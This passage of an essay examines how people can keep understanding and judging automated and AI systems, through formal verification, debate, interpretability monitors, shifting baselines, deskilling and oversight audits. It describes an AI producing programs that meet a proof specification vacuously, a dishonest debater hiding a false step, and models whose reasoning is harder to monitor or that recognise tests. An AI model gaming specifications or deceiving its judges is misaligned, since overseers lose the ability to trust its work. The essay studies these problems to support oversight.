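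Once a checking program accepts a proof, it doesn't matter who wrote it. The reader has to trust only the program and the statement of what has been proved. This removes most of Goldman's difficulty about technical arguments, but, as Rosenberg warns, the statement may still not match what its writers had in mind.

Suppose the benefits office wants a program to sort waiting claims, oldest first, so that clerks deal first with whoever has waited longest. A programmer writes a specification. If *L* is the list that the program produces, then for every position *i* except the last,

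date(*L*[*i*]) ≤ date(*L*[*i* + 1]).

An AI writes a program together with a proof that it meets the specification, and the checker accepts the proof. The program returns an empty list whatever claims it receives. This meets the specification because an empty list has no neighbouring claims that could be in the wrong order.

The programmer then requires the output to be as long as the input. The next program repeats the first claim until the list is long enough. Every copy has the same date as its neighbour, so this proof is valid too. Finally she requires each claim to appear in the output exactly as often as in the input, and the resulting program really sorts.

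The system orders claims by the date on the file, which the office updates whenever a claimant sends in a correction. A family that has waited four months and then reports a new telephone number therefore goes to the back of the queue, even though the proof that the system meets its specification is still valid. A clerk who knew the family would notice the problem at once, but a mathematician studying the specification might not.

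Mistakes of the kind described earlier occur in serious work. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, describes two attempts to put the disproof into Lean. In the first, an automated system needed number theory that Lean's library didn't contain, and filled the gap with placeholders that passed the check but proved nothing. In the second, a team wrote the two deepest results the argument depends on into the theorem as assumptions. The disproof itself was sound, and nine mathematicians published a paper confirming it on the day of the announcement. But only someone who knew the subject could tell how much each formal version established.

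Park would still require AI systems to state the claims behind serious decisions in a form that a computer can check, because this is better than a persuasive explanation in English. That seems right for the parts of a decision that can be stated exactly. "No claimant waits more than forty-two days" can be, but "nobody waits without a good reason" is much harder to state that way.

### Solved but not understood

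Mathematics in 2026 is the best test so far of what happens when machines supply correct answers faster than people can absorb them. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of flowing fluids and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize each. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that the solution took 88 hours and thousands of AI agents. Truthout's *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations* (2026) reports that the computing cost $15–20 million and that the team automatically converted the proof into a form a machine could check. By October, OpenAI had released more than 350 findings in many fields, according to Bumiller's *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*.

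Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration signed by him and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Famous problems used to be good landmarks because solving one required new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until the best reached the textbooks. AI companies treat the problems as benchmarks and rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly or pick out the new methods. Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI in mathematics. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, notes that he had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier.

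The mathematician Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people can't simply ask for the results they need and skip the explanations, because those who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know. This applies even to people who only want to use mathematics, although a correct theorem is just as correct if nobody understands it. The programmer with the sorting program had this problem. She got exactly what she asked for three times, and needed to understand sorting to see that she had asked for the wrong thing.

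In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, the computational biologist Pachter (2026) agrees with the medallists about the companies but denies that mathematicians have put understanding first either, or taken the care of students and ideas that the declaration describes. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that the idea of mathematical understanding has changed before. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, for instance, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can absorb. Nguyen expects that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what AI produces, and doesn't think this is necessarily a fault. Goldman would note that Nguyen works for one of the competing companies, and that the medallists are defending their own profession.

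Nguyen's village is a good description of what happened in May, when the nine mathematicians who confirmed the Erdős disproof also simplified it and explained it to their colleagues. It is unclear whether such a village could keep up with hundreds of results at once. Heidari and Mohseni suggest counting the findings that have been verified but not yet understood. They call a finding verified when people or machines have checked it by accepted methods, and understood when members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it. Researchers should state in a paper whether anybody can explain its result, and should say when an argument relies on a result nobody can explain. Funders should pay for explaining as research in its own right, starting with the findings that would do the most harm if they turned out to be wrong.

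Mathematicians can wait for an explanation, because an unexplained theorem does no harm and its proof will still be there in fifty years. An old payments program keeps affecting people even when nobody understands it. The label would be useful for such programs too. If the benefits rule had carried a note that nobody knew why it was there, the young programmer might have looked for what depended on it before she deleted it.

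### Who checks the explainer?

If specialists can't keep up, AI could explain what other machines do, but someone has to judge the explanation. A second AI could check it, and a third could check the second, but if the models share a blind spot, their agreement adds nothing. The chain has to end in something a person can judge. That could be a machine-checked proof, if the person can read the statement it proves, or a prediction that the person can test. For example, if the AI says that deleting a rule will make the cash forecast fail, the person can delete the rule on a test copy and see whether it does.

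Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more general method, debate, in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do, in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Suppose two grandmasters disagree about who is winning a chess game. A novice can't tell, but she can have them play on and recognise checkmate. In the benefits office, one model might argue that the delay still prevents fraud and cite a case from last March. The other might reply that a clerk had mistyped an address, and quote the file. The manager would then have to read only that file instead of thirty years of files.

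In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on debate between AI models. People answered questions about short stories they hadn't read, choosing between two answers. Two models that had the text each argued for a different answer and could quote passages from it. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent when a single model argued for one answer and 60 per cent when they had no help. The debaters were 2023 models, now very old, and the judges lacked the text rather than the ability to understand it. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried other subjects, including mathematics, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate still did better than a single adviser, but when the judge had the same information as the debaters, it didn't consistently do better than the judge working alone.

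In a 2025 experiment by Salman Rahman and colleagues, people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. The task was harder because the judges already had opinions on the subject. Overall, they were about ten percentage points more accurate after hearing two models debate than after hearing one adviser. The gain was about fifteen points for people with mainstream views but about five for sceptics, who most needed to change their minds.

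These results suggest that debate works better than trusting one persuasive machine. But every experiment used questions with known answers, which let the researchers mark them. The results are weaker evidence that debate would help with the judgements that matter most to heirs, such as whether a six-week wait is acceptable, because those have no known answers.

Theorists have also found that a dishonest debater could win by splitting a false claim into hundreds of plausible steps, one of them wrong, so that neither the opponent nor the judge can find the error. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a form of debate in which the honest side can win without finding it. They proved that this works if the final answer doesn't depend on tiny errors in estimating how likely each step is to be true. Many real arguments probably don't meet that condition, and nobody has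 shown how to tell beforehand which ones do.

### Putting a model's activity into words

An AI model consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training rather than ordinary source code, and nobody wrote down what the numbers mean. Interpretability researchers are trying to find out. If they succeed, people will have evidence about a model that doesn't come from the model's own account of itself, much as the subpostmasters needed evidence that didn't come from Horizon.

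In 2023 researchers found combinations of artificial neurons that seemed to stand for single ideas, such as God, and hoped to map whole models this way. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the problems that followed. Different teams drew different maps of the same model. The combination for God might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to God. For practical jobs such as detecting lies, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods. By December 2025 Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for narrower problems on which it could measure progress, for reasons Smith and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

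Anthropic's team reported a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team used to aim at a full account of how models work and now favours research that can help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult. Work on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text has gone better, and the company is using them to build monitors for its models in everyday use. But the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

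One reason to hurry is that the easier method, reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, is becoming less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

The hopeful reading is that new tools are arriving just as people need them and are improving quickly. One of them, the Jacobian lens, estimates how small changes in the activity inside a model would affect the words it produces, and so which words that activity stands for. It averages over many places in a text, some of which add mostly noise. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described a version that groups similar activity and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.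 In their tests, it more reliably revealed the intermediate ideas that a model used to reach an answer. For example, to name the capital of the country that contains Kilimanjaro, a model first has to identify Tanzania, and such a tool may show this step even if the model never writes the country's name. It might also show that a model has identified a prompt as a likely test. Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented the result as preliminary.

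A skeptic could say that the researchers have given up on understanding these systems and now only monitor them. A monitor can catch a bad intention without anyone knowing how the model came to have it or when it will appear again. It is also hard to learn how much a monitor misses, because that requires another way to find out what the model was thinking. Companies do much of this research on their own models, so Goldman's advice about interests applies to them as it did to Fujitsu.

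Both readings fit the evidence. The hopeful one may matter more for the next few years, since a monitor that catches half of the problems is useful, but the doubtful one is closer to the truth for people who want to understand the systems they depend on. Park recalls an experiment in which researchers trained a small network to do modular arithmetic, the kind people use when they add hours on a clock. The researchers worked out that the network had learned to turn addition into rotation around a circle, using mathematics that nobody had taught it. They could recognize this only because they already knew that mathematics. A large model may rely on patterns that nobody has a name for, and a tool that translates them into English will still produce an English word, even if no existing word fits.

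## Would later generations still notice that the effects had become unacceptable?

Even if specialists and machines could together explain every old program and list all its effects on people, people would still have to judge whether those effects are acceptable. They would judge by standards they had learned while living with the same programs. If a system changes what people expect as well as how they live, they could read an accurate account of a harm and see nothing wrong with it.

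### Wanting what the system provides

This is reverse adaptation, the narrowing of ends to fit the means that began in the benefits office with the "verification step". In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) contrasted it with the usual idea of tool use, in which someone decides what she wants, picks a tool, uses it, and compares the result with what she wanted. Winner thought this sequence was rare in large technical systems because hardly anybody takes part in all of it. Customers receive a product with no say in its goals, and employees look after one stage. People's wants then narrow to fit what is on offer. Someone who wants to get about comes to want a car, and therefore also the roads and filling stations that make a car useful.

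People's idea of success can narrow in the same way. Winner's example was the American college entrance tests of the 1970s, which computers scored from pencil marks on a sheet. Many pupils spent much of their last school year practising for them, and people worried that basic writing was getting worse because the tests didn't measure it. Teachers told the testing organisation that schools wouldn't value writing unless the tests required it. The schools had all adjusted to what a machine could mark, though none had decided that writing was unimportant.

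Organisations also deliberately shape what the public wants. Power companies at the time spent millions advertising luxury appliances while warning of an energy crisis. Winner refused to call the resulting wants false, since a man who says he must have an automatic garage door opener really does want one. He called them "not autonomous" because the firms had needed people to have them. He accepted that wants have always depended on what a society has to offer, but argued that nobody had ever cultivated them so deliberately or on such a scale.

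That answer is about quantity, and Winner did not measure anything. He claimed only that reverse adaptation would become more important as large systems spread, and he left others to test this. The school example also counts partly against the pessimist, because the teachers could see what was happening and complained about it.

In the short story *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined people who stop complaining. They live underground, each alone in a small room, and the Machine supplies their food, air, music and company. Its designers left full directions before they died, but each of their successors has mastered only part of them, and nobody understands the Machine as a whole.

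In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", Vashti hears gasping sighs in her music as the Machine begins to fail, and she complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus. She asks whether others have complained, but the Committee calls the question "unmechanical" and refuses to answer. Knowing about other complaints would have helped her judge whether the fault was in the Machine. Subpostmasters who rang the Horizon helpline might have benefited from the same information. Nobody repairs the Machine, and Vashti eventually hears the sigh as part of the melody, while other people get used to mouldy fruit and stinking bath water.

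Vashti's son Kuno does object. He has secretly trained himself to walk long distances and climbed to the surface, so he has something to compare the Machine with. Vashti has only her own memory, and she gets used to the faults within months. Forster's story is fiction and proves nothing about how people behave, but biologists have looked for a similar effect over longer periods among fishers.

### Each generation's idea of normal

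*Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (Pauly, 1995) argued that fisheries scientists take the fish stocks they find at the start of their careers as normal and measure later losses from there. The next generation starts with fewer fish and treats that as normal. If stocks halve during each career, every generation reports a loss of half, but after three careers only an eighth of the fish are left. Pauly wanted scientists to take old stories seriously as evidence. For instance, a colleague's grandfather had complained in the 1920s about bluefin tuna getting caught in his mackerel nets, in waters between Denmark and Sweden where the tuna had since disappeared.

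Sáenz-Arroyo, Roberts and colleagues (2005) studied this question in *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* by surveying 108 Mexican fishers from three generations. Stocks there had fallen steeply for sixty years. Compared with the young fishers, the old ones named five times as many species and four times as many fishing sites that had once been plentiful and were now depleted. They had also caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper on their best day ever.

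These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because a man who has fished for fifty years has had five times as long to watch species disappear as a man who has fished for ten. Both may be accurately reporting what they have seen. The better evidence is that few of the young fishers realised large fish had ever been common.

*Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, a survey of 214 fishers in the Brazilian town of Arraial do Cabo, contains a clearer case. Of the older men who haul nets from the beach, 73 per cent thought people had overfished a certain shark, while beginners thought it was naturally rare. Both groups knew the shark was scarce, but only the older men saw this as a loss.

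Papworth, Rist and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, thought that people had discussed the syndrome far more than they had demonstrated it. To demonstrate it, researchers must compare people's perceptions with independent evidence that the environment has changed. The paper also distinguished younger generations who never knew the earlier conditions from individuals, like Vashti, who forget what they once knew. Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, still found little empirical evidence, and added some by asking hundreds of people in Britain about ten bird species and comparing the answers with past records. Younger people were generally worse at recognising change, but according to Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020),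 those who knew about birds and spent time around them could do as well as older people.

Only part of this carries over to technical systems. The fishers, young and old, presumably all wanted plenty of large fish, but the younger ones were wrong about a fact, and an old photograph or logbook could have corrected them. Winner and Forster worried about people who know the facts and no longer mind, and a survey of fish can't show whether that happens.

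Expectations of technology also rise. People who grew up with piped water get angry after a day without it, though their great-grandparents carried water from a well. Most systems get better in some ways and worse in others, so a young benefits clerk may expect faster bank transfers than an older one does, but hardly notice that nobody answers the telephone.

Researchers could test for shifting baselines in the benefits office more easily than at sea, because the office has a record of every payment. They would ask clerks of different ages how long claimants used to wait, then check their answers against the records. The records would help less with things nobody wrote down, such as how often a clerk used to bend a rule for a family in trouble.

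### Losing practice at judging

Bending a rule well takes practice. Green, in *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling*, defines moral deskilling as losing the skill of making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. The idea comes from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, whose *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2014) compared it with the way automation stripped the practical knowledge of machinists and artisans of its economic value. If people acquire moral skills by using them, and good character depends on those skills, a machine that takes over the occasions for using them could do lasting damage. Vallor's examples were automated weapons, new media and social robots.

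This is Bainbridge's point about plant operators applied to conscience, and it affects later generations in a similar way. A clerk who once decided hardship cases herself may still recognise a cruel result from the program. Her successor, who has only passed on the program's decisions, has had less chance to learn how. Vallor thought technology could also teach moral skills, but that commercial and cultural pressures weren't pushing it that way. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), she added that machine expertise, or something that merely looks like it, would become an increasingly convenient substitute for human judgement.

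Vallor offered a hypothesis with examples. Researchers can measure whether a doctor misses more growths after working with AI because a pathologist can say which growths were there, but nobody has a list of correct moral decisions to compare with a clerk's.

The closest thing to a measurement is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. Among other things, the study looked for people who handed over their moral judgements, for example by asking the assistant whether they were good people. Severe cases, in which users did this systematically, made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Users' ratings were more often positive for conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, judgements or actions.

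Sharma's team then searched for signs that the harm had happened. They found people who had acted on false beliefs, and others who had sent messages the assistant wrote and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They found no case in which somebody's moral judgement had definitely gone wrong. But the signs they could look for were mostly regret and resentment, and a person who regrets a message still holds the standard it violated. Someone whose standards had changed would not regret the message, so this method could not have found her. The team acknowledged that its counts were probably too low.

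Sharma and colleagues also point out that losing a skill need not affect people's judgement. People who use satellite navigation have mostly lost the ability to steer by the stars, but they know where they want to go as well as ever. Vallor's worry applies only to skills that people need to see what is happening, care about it and act accordingly.

### Ideas that no longer need people

A more ambitious version of the argument concerns the culture that gives people their standards. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, treat beliefs, customs and values as things that spread from person to person and compete for followers. Some spread because they help people and others because they exploit them, but until now all of them have needed people to survive, which has limited the damage they could do. A sect that forbids its members to have children must keep finding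 converts or die out, as the Shakers in the United States nearly have.

According to Kulveit's team, AI could remove this limit. If machines write most of what people read, recommend it, discuss it with them and learn from one another's output, an idea could spread because machines reproduce it easily, whatever its effect on people. It could also spread faster than societies develop what the team calls cultural antibodies, like the wariness people slowly acquired towards spam and addictive social media. The team doesn't expect people to notice and stop this in time, because the companies that profit would use their wealth to influence opinion and law.

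Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and all this became training text for later models. Other companies' models could soon imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm. It is also a weak example of culture without people, since it spread largely because people found it fascinating.

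*Memetic Capture* (2026) takes the argument further by claiming that the trouble starts in culture, because people govern the economy and the state by the values they get from culture. Its evidence is that recommendation algorithms have already made politics more extreme, though researchers disagree about how much.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. In real societies people interpret what is happening to them, argue about it, organise and fight back. Technology opens a door, in a phrase Jedlička takes from the historian Alex Roland, and people decide whether to go through it. They may even react too early, as when customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička cites Winner when describing the view that technology drives society by its own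 momentum. This is a little unfair, as Winner wrote that the car doesn't literally drive itself and that the trouble lies in the relationship between the car and the driver.

Jedlička's objection is strong for the next few decades, and the public quarrels over AI support it. It is weaker for later generations, because people who resist a new system usually remember life without it, and their grandchildren won't. As Jedlička says, the paper's historical comparisons are meant to illustrate patterns, not to predict what AI will do.

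Machines can also raise human standards. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes what happened after AI programs surpassed people at the board game Go. Professionals studied the programs' strange moves, and their own play became better and more inventive. But Go has a fixed goal that nobody disputes, so the players could improve without having to ask whether it was the right one.

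### When the heirs are right

Earlier standards were often no better than later ones, although people who worry about corrupted standards assume they were. Teachers in British state schools caned children until the 1980s. A headmaster in 1950 who asked whether later generations would still recognise unacceptable behaviour might have been dismayed to learn that they wouldn't beat a boy for rudeness. He would have described them much as Forster described the people who got used to bad fruit. Later generations will surely look back on some of today's ordinary practices as we look back on the cane, and we can't tell which.

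Heirs may then face the opposite problem, the one Weizenbaum feared, in which a system nobody can change holds them to values they have given up. Suppose the benefits program was written when the law recognised only a man and a woman as a couple. When the law changes, the program still rejects two women who claim together, so the clerks enter one of them as a lodger, and the couple gets the wrong amount. Everyone in the office may think this is wrong. Their judgement is better than that of the program's makers, but what the women receive still depends on the old judgement. Anyone who tried to protect today's standards by building them permanently into machines would be deliberately creating the same problem for later generations.

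Kulveit and colleagues concede that what people want is largely a product of their culture, but argue that one can still study whether a culture is good for the people in it. The modern Western idea that individual freedom is central to a good life, for example, would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many past societies. Studying whether a culture is good for people works best for harms such as hunger, pain and early death. Habit does not make people content with the paralysis that badly processed cassava causes. People get used much more easily to losing privacy, free time or the chance to ask an official for a reason. In these cases, the people who have to judge whether the loss matters no longer miss what was lost.

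### Would they agree if they knew?

Distrusting any new standard produced by the system it favours is too broad a way to separate corrupted standards from ones that have merely changed. Winner's distinction between autonomous wants and the rest suggests something like this test. Soap manufacturers spent heavily in the early twentieth century to persuade people to wash more often, and few of us would want to reverse the result. Historians credit the decline of child labour partly to better machinery and higher wages, but people who learn this don't want to bring child labour back.

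A better test is whether people would endorse the change if they knew what had caused it and could still choose otherwise. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued similarly that people's acceptance of a political power doesn't help to justify it if the power itself produced that acceptance by coercion.

The change in attitudes to caning passes this test. People came to reject it through argument, campaigns and lawsuits by parents, and a teacher who reads that history has no reason to want the cane back. The young fishers' idea of a normal sea fails, because they would hardly prefer the sea they know if somebody could bring the grouper back. The verification step also fails, because a clerk would stop defending it if she learned that the wait began with a fraud ring that is long gone and that she was free to pay people on time.

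The test is much less reliable when a change has affected the person taking it. If someone had told Vashti in the first month that the sigh in her music was an unrepaired fault, she might have demanded a repair. A year later, she might well have said that she preferred the piece with the sigh. She would have known the cause and approved of the result, so her new standard would have passed the test, for the same reason that Sharma's search for regret would have missed her. A standard that fails the test is therefore very probably bad, but a corrupt one can also pass.

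Each condition also requires something that heirs often lack. To know what caused the change, they need records or witnesses. If they get the history from the organisation that benefits, or from an AI model it supplies, they may hear a flattering version. They also need to be able to choose otherwise in practice, not just on paper. Vashti couldn't live without the Machine, so her approval was weak evidence in its favour. A person who has lived both ways is a better judge, which is why Kuno's opinion counts for more than his mother's. The benefits office could get similar evidence by paying some claimants on time as a trial, then asking them and the clerks who dealt with them whether they wanted the delay back.

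When nobody has lived both with and without a system, the direction in which standards have changed is still a clue. It is suspicious when they keep moving towards whatever is easiest for the system's operators. In Forster's "The Machine Stops", people lower their expectations only where the Machine fails. By contrast, turning against child labour made life harder for mill owners, and turning against the cane made it harder for teachers to keep order. But a shift that suits the operators doesn't prove that the effects have become unacceptable, since people also have good reasons to stop wanting things. Few sailors mind that they can't find their position from the stars, though this benefits the makers of satellite navigation.

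## What keeps the ability to judge alive, and how well does it work?

The US Naval Academy had stopped teaching future officers to navigate by the stars, but it brought the lessons back in 2015 because an enemy might jam or hack satellite navigation. This was an easy case, since the Navy knew exactly which skill it had lost and who could still teach it. Airlines have a harder problem, because flying by hand involves several skills that fade at different rates.

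### What airline pilots forget

Airline pilots usually fly by hand only during take-off and landing. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested how this affects their skills by putting 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for about five hours. They averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours each, mostly in planes with a computer that handles navigation. In the simulator, they flew an arrival, a landing approach and an abandoned landing with different amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out their requests but gave no advice. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots being tested whether they were thinking about the flight or about something else.

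The pilots could still steer with the autopilot and its guidance display off. They went off course only once in 48 attempts during the arrival, although just two of the 16 said they ever practised flying this way. They held their speed less well when they had to abandon a landing.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking. When they had to navigate by radio beacons, working out for themselves where they were and what came next, only one of the 16 got through without a significant error. Four didn't set the final approach course printed on their chart, and three went below the minimum height. The experimenters also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but about a third didn't look at the working instruments elsewhere in the cockpit. When every airspeed reading became false, 15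 of the 16 trusted the readings until the stall warning went off.

Nobody had tested these pilots before they got used to automation, so we can't tell from the study how much skill they had lost. Pilots whose thoughts strayed more from the flight made more navigation errors, and this straying accounted for about 30 per cent of the differences between pilots in these errors. Perhaps people keep the skill if they follow closely what the computer is doing, though some people may just concentrate better than others. Casner and colleagues suggested more practice at the thinking or more active monitoring but, like Bainbridge, weren't sure that anyone can get better at watching a machine that seldom fails.

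American rules already required some practice. eCFR's *§ 121.423 Pilots*, adopted a year before the study appeared, requires airline pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator every two years. One of them covers the loss of reliable airspeed, the failure that began the events leading to the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. *Flightpath Management* (2022), non-binding advice from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), goes further. It encourages airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand when conditions are suitable, and it says pilots should practise mental skills too. It also tells airlines not to set practice quotas, such as ten hours a month, without scientific evidence for them.

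The FAA also warns that pilots know the standard exercises so well that passing them may not measure their skill. Casner's results support this, since pilots who practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training handled the failures no better than other pilots. Airlines may be rehearsing the same few failures each time.

The benefits office could copy the idea cheaply by having each clerk decide fifty real claims once a year from the files, without the program, and then compare the answers. A clerk who reads the file of a woman who has moved twice would pay her on time, then see that the program had held her money for six weeks. This would lead somebody to ask why the rule exists, though the exercise wouldn't provide the answer. It would also give the clerk some practice at deciding what a claimant is owed.

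### A shrine rebuilt every twenty years

At Ise in Japan, carpenters rebuild the main shrine buildings about every twenty years on an empty plot beside the old ones. The custom goes back to the late seventh century. Other craftspeople remake the shrine's furnishings, robes and swords. The most recent rebuilding, in 2013, took years to prepare, used more than ten thousand cypress trees and cost about 55 billion yen, then more than $500 million.

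Because the shrine is rebuilt every twenty years, a carpenter can help as an apprentice at one rebuilding, take charge of work at the next, and perhaps live to advise on a third. The apprentices do real work, since the new shrine has to stand. This fits Naur's view, because each newcomer works beside somebody who has done the job before.

The regular rebuilding of the Inner Shrine at Ise did stop once. During the civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, nobody fully rebuilt it for more than 120 years, so no carpenter who took part in the revival had ever seen a full rebuilding. They could consult descriptions written as early as 804, and carpenters elsewhere in Japan had kept building shrines and temples. Historians also think the buildings have changed over the centuries, for instance by gaining metal ornaments. Ise is therefore good evidence that regular work preserves a craft,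 but weaker evidence that it preserves every detail or that a single interruption destroys the craft.

The carpenters succeed if the new shrine is like the old one, and they don't have to decide what it is for. If the benefits office rebuilt its program the same way every twenty years, each new version would still hold payments for forty-two days. Rebuilding helps people judge a program only if they start from what claimants need and require every old rule to be justified again. This takes much more work than copying, and it is riskier, because some of the odd rules will turn out to have been right.

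### Writing the reasons down

The obvious way to keep a reason from being forgotten is to write it down. Software teams do this with architecture decision records, which the programmer Michael Nygard popularised in 2011. Each record is a page or two, kept with the code, that gives the situation, the decision and its expected consequences. A record for the benefits rule could have read: "Fraud ring using empty flats; hold payment after two moves; review when the local offices share a register." The last clause is the most valuable, because a reader who knows nothing else about the rule can use it to tell when the original reason may no longer apply.

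Documents can't carry a programmer's whole theory of a program, as Naur suspected, but the office needed only one fact about some empty flats to judge the delay. Usually nobody writes such a note, because the person who could is busy, already knows the reason, and will have left by the time it helps anyone.

Industries where accidents can kill many people make such writing compulsory. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. British nuclear regulators rely on safety cases, and Britain extended them to offshore oil after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument itself, which should force somebody there to understand the danger.

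Efforts to keep the ability to judge alive don't always work. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 men on board died. Fuel had probably leaked and reached a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case had been finished only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it treated it as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft that had flown for over thirty years must be safe.

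Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, worries that AI will make this worse by producing such documents faster than anyone can absorb them. A persuasive case that nobody understands might be as bad as no support for the claim. Reviewers may also not notice their own ignorance. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people feel sure they understand a complicated thing until someone asks them to explain it step by step.

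Bloomfield proposes two further documents. An Understanding Basis sets out the case that the people making a particular decision understand enough to make it, including which simplifications they rely on and what might prove them wrong. In a Personal Understanding Statement, a participant explains in their own words what they understand, what they still doubt, and why this is enough for the decision. A colleague can then challenge it. The manager of the benefits office would have to write something like "I don't know why we hold these payments", which would make it hard to sign the next year's budget.

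These too could become paperwork, and an AI could write a fluent statement in seconds. Bloomfield proposes testing the reviewers. An organisation could give them a plausible but flawed analysis, have them retell a formal argument as an ordinary story, or take away the AI and see whether they can still defend the decision. Bloomfield calls the work preliminary, and nobody has yet tried it on real decisions.

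### A warning for 10,000 years

The longest-term attempt to pass on a reason concerns nuclear waste. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico stores plutonium-contaminated waste from weapons work in a salt bed about 650 metres underground. The United States requires the site to stay safe for 10,000 years, and the most likely danger is that someone will drill into it. Sandia National Laboratories asked two teams, which included a linguist, anthropologists and astronomers, how to warn future drillers, and published their answers in 1993.

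The teams assumed that no language would last, so they combined written warnings in several languages with pictures and with landscapes meant to frighten, such as a field of huge stone thorns. They also arranged the information in levels, from "something man-made is here" through "it is dangerous" to a full account of what is buried there and why. The report's best-known lines describe the site as "not a place of honor".

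Nobody can test whether a warning will still work in the distant future. The oldest writing is only a little over 5,000 years old, and for many centuries nobody could read it. A strange and forbidding monument might attract people, as the pyramids attracted robbers. Archaeologists would dismiss a warning without a believable reason as a curse and keep digging.

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, which advises governments, worked on the same problem from 2011 to 2018 and relied much less on monuments. It recommended combining many methods, including archives in several places, a short summary for the public, markers, and above all people near the site who keep discussing it. If one method fails, another may lead someone to repair it. The agency also had a different aim, which was to help later generations make their own informed decisions about the waste, not just to scare them off.

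Villagers on Japan's coast put up stones after tsunamis. In the hamlet of Aneyoshi, a stone from the 1930s carries a warning not to build below it. The residents obeyed, and the 2011 tsunami stopped short of their houses. In many other places, people had forgotten the stones or built below them anyway. Aneyoshi's success covers only about eighty years, or about one long lifetime, and its residents could understand the stone's purpose by looking at the sea.

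### Examining the people who approve

Checking a document doesn't show whether its readers still understand it, so a company could test the readers. Bodkin and colleagues have worked out in detail how an AI company might do this. They start from a proposal by Lin and colleagues (2026) that human oversight becomes meaningless below a minimum level of understanding, the "Cognitive Integrity Threshold". Lin and colleagues would regularly test people without AI help, and want institutions to take corrective action when understanding falls too low. But they don't set out an audit process for AI companies or require work to stop after a failure.

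Under Bodkin's scheme, outside auditors who are experts in the field first spend a couple of weeks learning how the company works. They then follow its projects and choose contributions to examine, such as a finished experiment or a change in how a model is trained. A single contribution may consist of hundreds of edits by AI agents. The auditors pick some at random and others because the records suggest that nobody paid them much attention.

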